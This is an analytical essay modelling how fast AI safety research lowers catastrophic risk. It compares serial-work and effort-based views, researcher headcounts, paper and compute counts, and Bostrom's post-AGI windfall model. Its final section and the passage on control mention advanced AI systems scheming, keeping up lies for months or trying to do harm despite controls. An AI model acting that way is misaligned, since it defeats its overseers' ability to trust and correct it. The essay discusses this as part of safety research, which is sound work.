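The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the premise in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay in 2013. He gave less than a 1 percent probability to the full chain of assumptions by which economic growth would do harm. Yudkowsky answered that the dispute depended on whether safe AI involves insight-heavy problems that are harder to divide up than the many ways of building an unsafe system. He put the odds that it does at between two to one and four to one. He conceded that this was the main weak point in his case, but thought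 the opposite claim was weaker still. Christiano replied that even if safe AI depends on solving particular theoretical problems, it was unclear why more researchers would make things worse. He granted that a safe dam may require a theoretical understanding of dams, but thought it ridiculous to conclude that putting more people to work on a dam makes them less likely to understand it in time.

In a later interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano discussed speeding up all AI progress, including safety, by 20 percent. He thought this would matter little for alignment, since it would mostly make everything happen sooner. But people sometimes trace his disagreement to this interview, and an answer in the forum thread *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* describes him there as apparently rejecting the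 idea that safety research is less parallelizable.

That conflicts with Soares's model only if "everything" excludes the 25-year chunks. With AGI 26 years away, a 20 percent speed-up brings it to 21.7 years. If the chunks also go 20 percent faster, they take 20.8 years and still finish in time. If they cannot go faster, they finish more than three years too late. Christiano's indifference is reasonable if whatever accelerates AI also accelerates careful thought. Better tools might accelerate it a lot, but more computing power and more programmers might do little.

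Capability research has some serial steps. Trammell notes that a training run includes computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but do not shorten each experiment. A factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers it had, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Research on computer chips may be closer than safety research to the point where adding people no longer speeds up the work. One of Yudkowsky's commenters argued that the chip industry already has so much money that it has probably used up the gains from working in parallel, while safety research has not.

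Trammell thinks better simulators or better ways of coordinating AI agents can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. He also thinks a shortage of research inputs has usually held technology back more than a lack of such tools. That is evidence against the view that research in general needs elapsed time, though the view may still hold for a young field without settled concepts. He says hardly anyone has studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate one another's work. Such a test would be less informative about alignment, where much of the difficulty lies in defining the problem.

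The comparison with capability research affects how much time safety researchers will have. But if governments or companies deliberately give them an extra year, what they can do with it depends only on how serial the safety work is.

### Other processes that run on the clock

Some parts of safety work take time for reasons unrelated to deep theory. The most familiar reason is training. A doctorate takes around five years, so a large scholarship programme that starts today would add few independent researchers during a two-year delay. Existing teams also have trouble absorbing newcomers quickly. Robert Wiblin remarked, in the interview he and Harris published, that a safety team can only grow so fast, even when there are more good candidates than it can hire. Unlike Soares's chunks, training postpones the benefit of hiring without cancelling it, so the scholarships could still transform the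 field over 20 years.

Institutions also take time to develop. An inspectorate has to recruit staff, write rules and handle real cases before companies know what its rules mean in practice. More money can pay for more inspectors, but it cannot compress several years of precedents into one year.

Only certain faults require watching AI systems in use for a long time. If a fault has the same small chance of appearing in any system in any year, watching 1,000 systems for one year provides as much evidence as watching 100 systems for ten. If the fault appears only after three years, perhaps because a system gradually accumulates memories or responsibilities, a one-year trial will miss it no matter how many copies take part. Developers can run a system faster inside a simulation, but they have to trust that the simulated people and organisations change as real ones would over three years.

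### What this implies for the yearly rate

Taken literally, Soares's model does not give a constant r. If launching stays equally dangerous until researchers finish the last chunk, the transition risk stays level for 25 years and then drops all at once. The rate would be roughly constant if the work instead consisted of many shorter serial steps, each removing the same share of the remaining risk. If every step takes five years and removes a fifth of the remaining risk, r averages 4.5 percent a year.

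Uncertainty about the length of the work can have the same effect. Let D now be the unknown number of years the serial work needs, and suppose for simplicity that finishing it removes all the risk. Someone judging a future launch date t would then put the risk at

R(t) = R₀ × Pr(D > t)

where R₀ is today's risk and Pr(D > t) is the probability that the work remains unfinished at that date. If D follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 25 years, this becomes R₀e^(−t/25), so r is 1/25, or 4 percent a year. The uncertainty here concerns the length of a path that everybody has to follow, so extra attempts do not help in the way they did when some visions were quicker than others. The number of researchers appears nowhere in the formula, and doubling the field leaves r at 4 percent. Support that shortened every step by a fifth would reduce the mean to 20 years and raise r to 5 percent.

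Under other beliefs about D, the rate changes greatly over time. Someone who considers every length from 20 to 40 years equally likely should set r at zero for the first 20 years. It then jumps to 5 percent, reaches 10 percent after 30 years and keeps climbing. A five-year delay at the start would not immediately reduce risk, though it could still determine whether the work finishes before somebody launches. The elapsed-time view therefore supports the claim that r is insensitive to funding better than it supports the claim that r is constant.

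Even on this view, more funding and researchers can help. In the toy model, funding matters until the field has enough people to finish the divisible work in 25 years. If researchers pursue separate visions, it continues to matter as long as extra attempts improve the odds of success. Soares wants a larger network of researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed minds, even though he regards this work as much more serial than most alignment work. Economic studies of crowding can show how little extra researchers add in other fields, but his argument doesn't require them to add nothing.

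## The view that accumulated effort sets the pace

If most safety work divides well among many people, it makes sense to measure a delay by the work people do during it. A year in which nobody worked on safety would leave the transition risk unchanged. A year with twice the staff, money and computing power would be worth nearly two ordinary years, unless the extra people got in each other's way.

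The history of the field gives this view some appeal. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists organisations that do technical AI safety research, with their founding dates and 2025 staff numbers. If every organisation had always been its 2025 size, the total would be about 570 researcher-years from 2000 to 2016, and 604 in 2025 alone. Most of these organisations started smaller, so the real contrast is probably greater. At a constant yearly rate of progress, those 17 years would have lowered the logarithm of the risk 17 times as much as 2025 did, even though only about 34 people were working in an average year. Someone who agrees with Soares could reply that those few people produced many of the concepts that the 604 now use.

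Large scientific projects also show that thousands of people can work on one problem. McAleese mentions the Human Genome Project, with about 3,000 researchers in some 20 major centres, and the particle physics laboratory CERN, with about 3,000 researchers on site. He got these figures from a chatbot's web search, so they are rough. His comparisons also include the law of gravitation, which Newton worked out alone. The genome project could use a large staff because everybody knew what a finished genome would look like, and each centre could sequence a different stretch of it. Testing AI systems for flaws is a bit like this, much more so than working out what a safe system would be.

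### Why the date of the work matters

The simplest version of the effort view counts every researcher-year equally, whenever it happens. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord argues instead that an hour of work can be worth ten times more or ten times less depending on when it is done.

Later work can draw on better information. Ord calls the problem with early work nearsightedness, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Somebody may spend a decade making one kind of AI safer, only for developers to build another kind, mainstream researchers to solve the problem anyway, or later tools to make the job easy. Ord thinks it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done closer to the arrival of the danger.

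Early work has the advantage when its benefits last or multiply, and Ord gives three main cases. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less work if somebody redirects it early. Skills and well-run organisations are worth more the longer people have to use them, which is why students go to university at the start of their careers. Early work can also enlarge the field. Ord suggests that an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later, although he warns that very rapid growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. He also lists serial work, but he is less certain of it than of anything else on the list. The business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most, far less than Soares's 25.

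Ord therefore advised building up people, money and influence first and leaving most of the specific research until later. Surveys at the time gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by around 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a danger is real, or that gives the subject enough academic standing to attract others. One reader gave further reasons to do some research early, including that a movement that only talks about doing research tends to attract people who like talking about it.

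How long growth takes to produce a net benefit depends on numbers that Ord doesn't specify. Suppose the 600-person field from the earlier example spends a tenth of its time on recruiting and training, and this raises its growth from 21 to 25 percent a year. At first it falls behind where it would have been without the extra recruiting, because it does only 540 people's worth of research. Its cumulative effort catches up after about five and a half years and is 10 percent ahead after ten. The recruiting would therefore be a mistake if the delay lasted only two years. Even the ten-year gain is modest, since with a stock exponent of 0.5, an extra 10 percent of cumulative effort removes only about 5 percent of the remaining risk.

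Nearsightedness affects the yearly rate through cumulative effort, E. If old work has lost most of its relevance, E is smaller than the plain sum of researcher-years, and each new year adds a larger share to it. McAleese's list gives about 3,490 researcher-years up to the end of 2025, again assuming that every organisation has always been its present size. With β = 0.5, the formula r = βL/E gives a rate of 8.7 percent a year. Counting each researcher-year before 2020 as a tenth of one raises the rate to 11.5 percent. The change is fairly small because almost three quarters of the researcher-years come from 2020 or later.

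### Diminishing returns from not knowing how hard the problem is

The power law used so far assumes that researchers solve easy problems first. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, arrives at diminishing returns by another route, which needs no sequence of easy and hard problems at all. Suppose safety is a single problem that takes a fixed but unknown amount of work. Someone might think it could need anything from 1,000 to 100,000 researcher-years and have no idea where in that range the answer lies. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 is then as likely to solve it as going from 10,000 to 100,000, though the second step takes ten times the work. The chance of success, P, is roughly a straight line in the logarithm of total effort:

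P = a + b ln E

One more researcher-year adds b/E to the chance of success, so each one matters less as the total grows. With the range in this example, each doubling of cumulative effort adds about 15 percentage points. A field that grows by 21 percent a year doubles its total every 3.6 years, so its chance of success rises by about 4 points a year as long as the growth lasts and the total stays within the range. This is one way to justify the expectation, mentioned earlier, that risk falls by a fixed number of points each year. The proportional rate r then rises as the risk shrinks, whereas under the power law it stays constant.

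Cotton-Barratt used the formula to ask whether researchers in 2015 should prepare for AI that arrived within 20 years or in the five decades after that. His colleagues' median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work on the early case would be 1.5 times as well aimed, and that the late case would eventually receive ten times the resources. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work was worth about three times as much on the early case as on the late case. When he assumed instead that every piece of work attracts proportionally more work later, the late case came out ahead by about half. Neither result is firm, since the guesses for the ratio of resources alone ran from 1.4 to 30.

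A reader of Ord's essay objected that whoever solves the easy problems first leaves the harder ones to everyone else, so the field as a whole gets no further. The objection applies to any claim that early work counts for more merely because little came before it. It is correct when later researchers have time to do the same work, but it fails in Cotton-Barratt's early case, where AI arrives before they can.

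### Counting people

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese first counted about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work such as policy and advocacy. One FTE is one full-time job or two half-time ones. In 2025 he counted about 1,100, of whom 604 were in technical research and about 500 in other work.

McAleese found as many safety organisations as he could and looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications. He then made what he describes as an intuitive guess at its FTEs. Readers corrected some of the guesses. One noticed that the list included the same research group twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other, and McAleese removed the duplicate.

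He fitted an exponential curve to the technical staff numbers for 2010 to 2025, which gave growth of 21 percent a year. His two technical headcounts, which rise from 300 to 600 in three years, imply faster growth of 26 percent a year. The fitted rate is lower partly because the curve includes the slow decade before 2020.

It also depends heavily on how McAleese estimated staff numbers for past years. He did not have yearly figures, so he assumed that every organisation had its 2025 staff from the day it opened. For example, he counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field that year. The curve's data show about 50, and McAleese agreed that this was too high. In 2022 he had instead assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily. The table applies both assumptions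 to his 2025 list.

| Assumed staff history | Technical staff in 2022 | Yearly growth, 2022 to 2025 | Researcher-years to end of 2025 | r in 2025 if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 staff in every past year | 386 | 16% | 3,490 | 8.7% |
| One person at founding, then steady growth | 158 | 56% | 1,930 | 15.7% |

A headcount of 604 implies a yearly rate of either 8.7 or 15.7 percent, depending only on when those people arrived. McAleese's 2022 count of 300 falls between the two reconstructions, which is some reason to prefer his 26 percent for recent years. But the later list covers more organisations, so part of the increase from 300 to 600 may be people he missed in 2022.

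That problem looks worse for the non-technical count, which rose from 100 to 500. Organisations founded before 2023 employ 294 of the people on the 2025 list. Some of them surely hired during those three years, but they are unlikely to have nearly tripled in size. At least one entry is also too high, according to a member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. McAleese gave the centre 25 FTEs, but this member thought that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the risks of advanced AI.

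Governments account for some of the genuine growth. The British and American AI institutes and the European AI Office have 135 people on the two lists, about an eighth of the total, and none of the three existed in 2022.

### Who is missing from the headcount

McAleese in effect counts the staff of recognised AI safety organisations, so he mostly misses academics who spend half their time on safety or who work on it full time in an ordinary computer science department. He may also undercount the staff of recognised groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley estimated its technical staff at 18, while McAleese lists 10. Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years each time he revised them, and inferred that the present total might be too low by 50 to 100 percent. McAleese answered that a longer list and the changed assumption about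 past staff could also explain the revisions.

The largest gap in McAleese's count is probably at the AI companies. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column from 2026, cites an estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. McAleese counts 85 technical researchers at the first three and does not list xAI. For Anthropic alone, Glass.ai has 119 and McAleese has 40. Glass.ai used a much broader definition, which included temporary fellows, people who report bugs for a reward and staff who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health. Even so, every company except xAI, which did not reply, called the estimate too low, though none offered a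 better one.

A steady undercount would not affect the yearly rate, because missing half of the people in every year halves both L and E and leaves r = βL/E the same. Errors that change over time do affect it. Replacing McAleese's 85 company researchers with Glass.ai's 373 people brings the 2025 total to 892. If the 288 extra people joined at the same pace as everybody else, r is still 8.7 percent, but if they all joined in 2025, it is 11.8 percent.

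Relabelling is an error of this kind. If 300 people who have spent years on the reliability of image recognition begin to call their work AI safety, the headcount rises by half in a year, although nobody is doing anything new. The calculated rate jumps because the formula adds these people to this year's effort and leaves out their earlier work.

Inexperience matters in a similar way. If nobody leaves, a field that grows by 21 percent a year always has about 32 percent of its people in their first two years. Newcomers may get half as much done as others, but because their share stays constant, useful work still grows by 21 percent a year. In a surge with 56 percent growth, 59 percent of the field would be in their first two years, and useful work would lag well behind headcount.

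Such a surge may be coming. By one estimate, short training fellowships will train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, several times the number of technical staff on McAleese's list. If a quarter of them found jobs in safety research, the field would nearly double. But organisations may not be able to hire that many, because they are short of senior researchers to supervise juniors and have become extremely selective. Counting people who enter training would therefore show much more growth than counting people in jobs.

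### Counting papers

Counting published papers avoids some of these problems, because it includes work by people outside safety organisations. In 2026 a small project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 9 papers from 2019 as AI safety, 48 from 2022, 370 from 2024 and 744 from 2025. The 2026 count was already 999 before that year's NeurIPS had taken place.

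From 2019 to 2025, the last year with all three conferences, the number of safety papers grew by 109 percent a year. The conferences also grew, by 29 percent a year, but the share of accepted papers on safety still rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

One of McAleese's readers estimated that the number of researchers making AI more capable grows by 30 to 40 percent a year. If so, safety researchers' share of AI research is shrinking, because their number grows by only 21 percent a year, even though their share appears to be growing rapidly in the conference headcounts.

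This is in large part because most safety papers now come from people McAleese does not count. The project obtained the full text of 954 of the papers from 2026 and found a known safety organisation or funder behind only 150 (16 percent). Among the 2019 papers, it found one behind five of nine. These figures are minimums because the search covered a fixed list of organisations and could miss an acknowledgement in an appendix. Still, they suggest that dedicated safety organisations now account for a small part of the published field.

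Changes in publishing habits probably explain some of the rest. When researchers send conferences work they would once have posted online, the paper count rises without any more research being done. Papers with a known safety organisation or funder behind them rose 30-fold from 2019 to 2026, while the staff on McAleese's list grew between four and a half and nine times from 2019 to 2025, depending on which staff history one assumes. Researchers are unlikely to have each become several times as productive. Many early safety researchers wrote blog posts and preprints instead of conference papers. A comment under *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* cites an analysis that found more than 400 new preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, in 2022, when the three conferences accepted only 48 safety papers.

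It is also unclear which papers should count as safety research. The largest category is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Another 457 concern training methods that make models behave as people intend, though some of that work mainly makes chatbots more useful. Only nine papers concern control, which means keeping a system from doing harm even if it is trying to. Someone who thinks catastrophe is most likely to come from a deceptive system might consider those nine more relevant than several hundred of the others. The classification also depends on how researchers describe their work, so a 2019 robustness paper and a 2026 paper on the same topic could be classified differently because "safety" has become a more fashionable word.

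### Counting money and computing power

Spending would be a natural measure of effort, since it covers salaries, equipment and computing power in one unit, but the totals are too vague to calculate a growth rate. A 2026 estimate is that between 30 and 60 grantmakers distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety worldwide. More than half of the philanthropic money probably comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy).

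Philanthropy also funds only part of AI safety research. Safety papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy 120 times, more than ten times as often as any other philanthropic funder, but those acknowledgements appear in about 5 percent of the papers. Universities, companies and public research councils presumably paid for most of the rest without recording it as AI safety spending.

More money does not reliably produce more research. If a company hires away a researcher by doubling her salary, spending on safety rises but the number of researchers stays the same. Grantmakers also report leaving promising projects unfunded because they lack the staff to assess them, so a large new donation might go unspent for a year or two before it funded any research.

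Computing power is easier to measure, at least for the companies that own it. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20 percent of its computing power to safety research, but Mint reports that the company dissolved the team responsible within a year. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, according to Aditya Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic called the figure conservative because it had counted computing as capability work whenever that computing served safety and capability equally.

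The share is a poor measure of how much safety research the company does. Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs far less computing than training frontier models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Theoretical work on a whiteboard uses none. The figure also covers only one week in July, so it can't show a growth rate, and an unusually large training run that week would have lowered the safety share without any change in safety work.

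Anthropic intends to publish these measurements regularly, so a series may follow. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also announces plans for independent evaluators to monitor the measurements. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, even a constant share provides four times as much each year.

### How the measure changes the yearly rate

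If progress follows a power law of cumulative effort with exponent β, and the field grows at a steady rate g, then the yearly rate of progress is r = βg. With β fixed at 0.5, each measure of the field's growth gives a different yearly rate.

| Measure of effort | Period | Yearly growth | r if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, McAleese's fitted curve | 2010 to 2025 | 21% | 9.5% |
| Technical staff, McAleese's two counts | 2022 to 2025 | 26% | 12% |
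| All safety staff, McAleese's two counts | 2022 to 2025 | 40% | 17% |
| Safety papers at three conferences | 2019 to 2025 | 109% | 37% |
| Computing power, fixed share for safety | Gan's assumption | 300% | 69% |

The value of β depends on the unit of effort, so the table does not give a range of estimates for the same quantity. If quadrupling the total of researcher-years halves the risk, quadrupling the total of papers must reduce it much less, because the number of papers grows much faster than the number of researchers. For all three measures to describe the same 9.5 percent yearly fall in risk, β has to be 0.5 for researcher-years, 0.13 for papers and 0.07 for computing power. A modeller who combines the growth rate of papers with a β guessed for researchers will get a rate of risk reduction about four times too high.

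With a matching β, the choice of measure makes no difference while every series keeps growing as before, but it makes a large difference once one of them stops. Suppose the field stops hiring but the number of papers published each year keeps growing as before, perhaps because more outside academics take up the subject. A modeller who counts researcher-years would expect r to fall from 9.5 to 4.9 percent within five years, as in the earlier example, while one who counts papers would expect no change.

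The faster a measure of effort has been growing, the more the rate of progress falls when that growth ends. If effort levels off, r after t years is βg/(1 + gt). One year after growth stops, the rate is 8.0 percent if researcher-years are the right measure, 5.5 percent if papers are, and 4.0 percent if computing power is. When a quantity has been quadrupling every year, nearly all of its accumulated total is recent, so one more year at a constant level more than doubles the total.

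Staff numbers are the least bad measure of human research effort, because changes in publishing habits and cheaper chips can't inflate them. McAleese's figures suggest that staff numbers grow 20 to 30 percent a year, which with β = 0.5 gives a yearly rate of progress of 9 to 13 percent. The figures leave out the academics who now write most of the published papers. If those academics are doing work that matters, the field's effort has grown faster than its headcount. But nobody has counted how many hours they spend on safety research, or how many of those hours they already spent on the same work before they called it safety.

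## The view that progress waits on capable AI

Some people think that neither extra years nor extra staff will lower the transition risk much until AI safety researchers have advanced AI systems. Headcounts and budgets measure how much work people do, but the value of that work may depend on what they have to work with. Before anyone isolates a new virus, even a thousand virologists can't test a vaccine against it, though they can equip laboratories and study related viruses.

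Once capable AI systems exist, researchers could study what flaws these systems have instead of guessing. They could also use the systems to do safety research, but relying on that research would also require some reason to trust the systems.

One of Soares's readers argued that study is important by comparing AI with nuclear fusion, where safety research is hard to separate from research on making a reactor work at all. The reader expected alignment to become a workable field only after AI had advanced further. Until then, theorists who could not test their ideas in experiments would make mistakes they could not detect.

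### A windfall after AGI

Bostrom builds this view into a later version of his model, in which the rate of safety progress changes when AGI becomes available. In Phase 1, before AGI is available, researchers can study weaker systems, develop theory and devise techniques that might scale up. He expects moderate progress in this phase because researchers don't know which algorithms AGI will use, and this limits what they can test.

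In Phase 2, the researchers have the system itself, so they can run it in confinement, look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows because researchers try the most promising ideas first, so he divides Phase 2 into four parts.

| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Share of remaining risk removed |
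|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (before AGI) | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% | 23% or 41% in five years |
| Phase 2a | 3.6 months | 70% | 30% |
| Phase 2b | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| Phase 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 23% or 41% |
| Phase 2d | no end | 2% | 2% each year |

Appendix E of Bostrom's paper explains how these rates combine. The model turns each yearly fall into a continuous rate, as his basic model does, and adds up the rates, weighted by the time spent in each period:

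R(t) = R₀ exp(−Σ rₖtₖ)

Here tₖ is the time spent in period k and rₖ is the rate in that period. In the 5 percent version, a year of waiting before AGI removes 5 percent of the remaining risk. The first year after AGI removes 43 percent, the second 12 percent and the third 5 percent. The first 1.3 years after AGI reduce risk as much as 12.7 years at the earlier rate.

These rates are assumptions. Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst followed by a slowdown, but he doesn't measure how large the burst would be. All eight of his scenarios use the same figures for phases 2a and 2b.

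He then calculates how long a planner should pause once AGI is available. The planner cares about people now alive, discounts the future by 3 percent a year, values a year of life after a successful launch twice as much as a year before it, and is moderately averse to risk. The table gives the best pause in the scenarios with 5 percent yearly progress in phases 1 and 2c. Each column heading gives the risk of launching today.

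| Years until AGI | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | none | 3.6 months | 11 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

No pause is longer than 6.3 years, even when a launch today would almost certainly end in catastrophe. With the 10 percent rates, the pause for a 50 percent risk ranges from 4.1 years if AGI is already here to 3.6 months if it is 20 years away.

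Many entries are 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when phases 2a, 2b and 2c end. This follows from the formula for the risk at which to launch, R* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), because the acceptable risk jumps whenever the rate of progress drops. With a 2.5 percent hazard, the acceptable risk is about 2 percent during Phase 2a, 8 percent during 2b, 32 percent during 2c and 54 percent during 2d. A system that carries a 50 percent risk when AGI arrives still carries 35 percent after Phase 2a, far above 8 percent, so the planner keeps waiting. By the end of Phase 2b the risk has fallen to 26 percent, which is below the new acceptable level of 32 percent, so the planner launches. The formula leaves out discounting, quality of life and risk aversion, yet it reproduces the whole first row of the table. The length of the pauses therefore depends mainly on when the windfall is assumed to end.

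Bostrom also lets the planner bring AGI forward. If AGI is five years away by default and the risk is 50 percent today, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which leaves a 26 percent risk at launch. Waiting the five years and then pausing for 1.3 would leave 20 percent, but the planner considers the extra safety too small to justify five more years of deaths. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doubts, though, that anyone can change much when AGI arrives, because that depends on technical difficulty and competition between companies.

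### Why the tests follow progress

So far the planner has known the risk exactly. In another version of the model, the risk when AGI arrives is one of seven equally likely values from 1 to 99 percent, and the planner learns about it from safety tests. The system is tested each time safety work removes another 20 percent of the remaining risk, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

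Bostrom ties the tests to progress because he regards designing a good test as part of safety research. People who make a system safer usually also learn how to test it. If the tests came on fixed dates, the planner could learn as much from a year of stalled research as from a productive one. With the 5 percent rates, the first four tests come about 2 months, 7 months, 20 months and 6 years after AGI arrives, and the fifth after nearly 17 years. Waiting through Phase 2d would therefore provide hardly any new evidence.

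Passing the first test lowers the planner's estimate of the risk from 40 to 24 percent, and failing it raises the estimate to 64 percent. Testing can make the average pause longer or shorter. In one scenario where AGI is already available, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. When Phase 2c is faster, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because the planner stops delaying systems that keep passing. The planner is better off in both cases, but only because the model assumes that a failed test postpones the launch. Someone who expects certain faults to appear only after years of use would also want some tests on fixed dates.

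### Later months and present models

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) makes a related argument about the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do most AI research and capabilities rise very quickly. The group thinks extra time is most valuable late in this period, because going too fast is more dangerous then and smarter AI systems can do more to help with alignment and governing the technology.

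This affects which kind of slowdown to choose. The government could make companies use 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project expects such a rule to gain most of its extra time while systems are still relatively weak. It would prefer a limit on the risk a company may create each month, as estimated by outside assessors. Companies could then move quickly while their systems were fairly harmless but would have to slow down later. The group admits this limit would be much harder to enforce, since it depends on the judgment of assessors whom companies would try to influence.

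Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks researchers already have systems worth studying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that taking an extra year or two to reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent that time on alignment.

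That year or two would be in Bostrom's Phase 1, when the risk falls by only 5 or 10 percent a year. Amodei gives no number in the passage, but if "greatly" means cutting the risk in half in two years, r is about 35 percent a year. Bostrom and Amodei also reach different conclusions about speed. If the windfall starts with AGI, there is a case for getting there quickly, but if it has already started, researchers would gain more from extra time with the models they have.

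Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how carefully its developers train it and how well they can see its internal workings. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies on behalf of the AI Futures Project that getting the risk very low would take many years. He does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work.

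This disagreement is partly about how much risk to accept. At 35 percent a year, reducing the risk from 50 to 25 percent takes two years, but reducing it to 1 percent takes 11. Someone could therefore agree with Amodei about the value of the next two years and still agree with Lifland about the length of the slowdown.

### Adding AI work to human work, or multiplying it

If AI systems will soon do most safety research, it is natural to ask whether people should bother doing much of it now. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a short essay from 2025, shows that the answer depends on how the two kinds of work combine. Let H be the research that people have done and M the research that AI systems do, both in researcher-years. In the additive model, alignment needs a certain total amount of work, and it doesn't matter who does it:

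total = H + M

In the multiplicative model, people increasingly direct and judge the work of AI systems, much as a professor supervises graduate students. The better they understand the subject, the more useful work they get out of the systems:

total = cHM

where c is a constant that sets the units.

Suppose AI systems will do a million researcher-years of work in the decisive period. Adding 10 percent to the roughly 3,490 human researcher-years on McAleese's list raises the total by 0.03 percent in the additive model and by 10 percent in the multiplicative one. If risk follows a power law with β = 0.5, the extra human work lowers the remaining risk by 0.02 percent in the additive model and by 4.7 percent in the multiplicative one.

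Some plans involve far more AI work than this. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *Plan A*, the United States and China jointly halt AI capability growth in the mid-2030s, at about the level of top human geniuses. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), expects the world to spend the decade or so after the halt using AI systems at that level for alignment research, for a total of tens of billions of researcher-years. If that work simply added to human work, everything safety researchers had done by 2025 would be less than a millionth of the total.

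The additive model can also explain a windfall as simply the result of more research labor. Suppose AI assistance suddenly raises the output of the field in the earlier example, which has 600 researchers and 3,150 past researcher-years, to that of 6,450 people. With β = 0.5, the risk falls from 50 to 26 percent in 1.3 years, as in Bostrom's schedule, and then falls more and more slowly. Fast progress after AGI would therefore not prove that researchers had needed to study the real system.

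In the multiplicative model, hurrying to AGI has a drawback that Bostrom's scenarios leave out, because they assume the same windfall however well researchers have prepared. With a 50 percent risk and AGI five years away, someone alive today has a 72 percent chance of surviving to a successful launch if developers build AGI now and pause for 1.3 years. Keeping the five years and then pausing gives 68 percent. But suppose researchers without those five years of preparation make progress only half as fast in phases 2a and 2b. Hurrying then gives 62 percent, so the planner should keep the five years. (These figures use only the 2.5 percent hazard and ignore discounting.)

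One reader of the essay expected AI research to be limited by how powerful a system developers dare to use, and doubted that people's understanding of a particular problem would limit it for long. The reader therefore recommended work on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check, such as reading a model's written reasoning or having AI systems debate each other. Better oversight would let developers use stronger systems at the same level of risk, and would help with everyone's research problems at once.

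The essay's writer answered that nobody can scientifically estimate the chance that a given system causes a catastrophe, so "the same level of risk" would mean little until fundamental research made such estimates possible. The reader then suggested a more modest standard, that a company's safety team should be equally worried by both plans. That standard is workable, but it makes the usefulness of AI help depend on how well a few people judge danger, much as in the multiplicative model.

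Much current work would be valuable in either model. The reader who favoured oversight also recommended conceptual and policy problems that AI will be slow to help with, and problems that people could prepare, over a few years, for AI to take over. For example, a theorist might spend three years making a vague question precise, and then thousands of AI systems could look for the proof.

### Whether findings carry over

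Studying present models helps lower the transition risk only if the findings also apply to systems that could cause a catastrophe. Alexander lists several reasons AI systems may become less aligned as they advance. They will pursue goals more independently, be better at sustained scheming, have options that never came up in training, and be clever enough to draw strange conclusions from what they learned. A method that makes a model honest when it cannot sustain a lie may not work on one that can keep up a lie for months.

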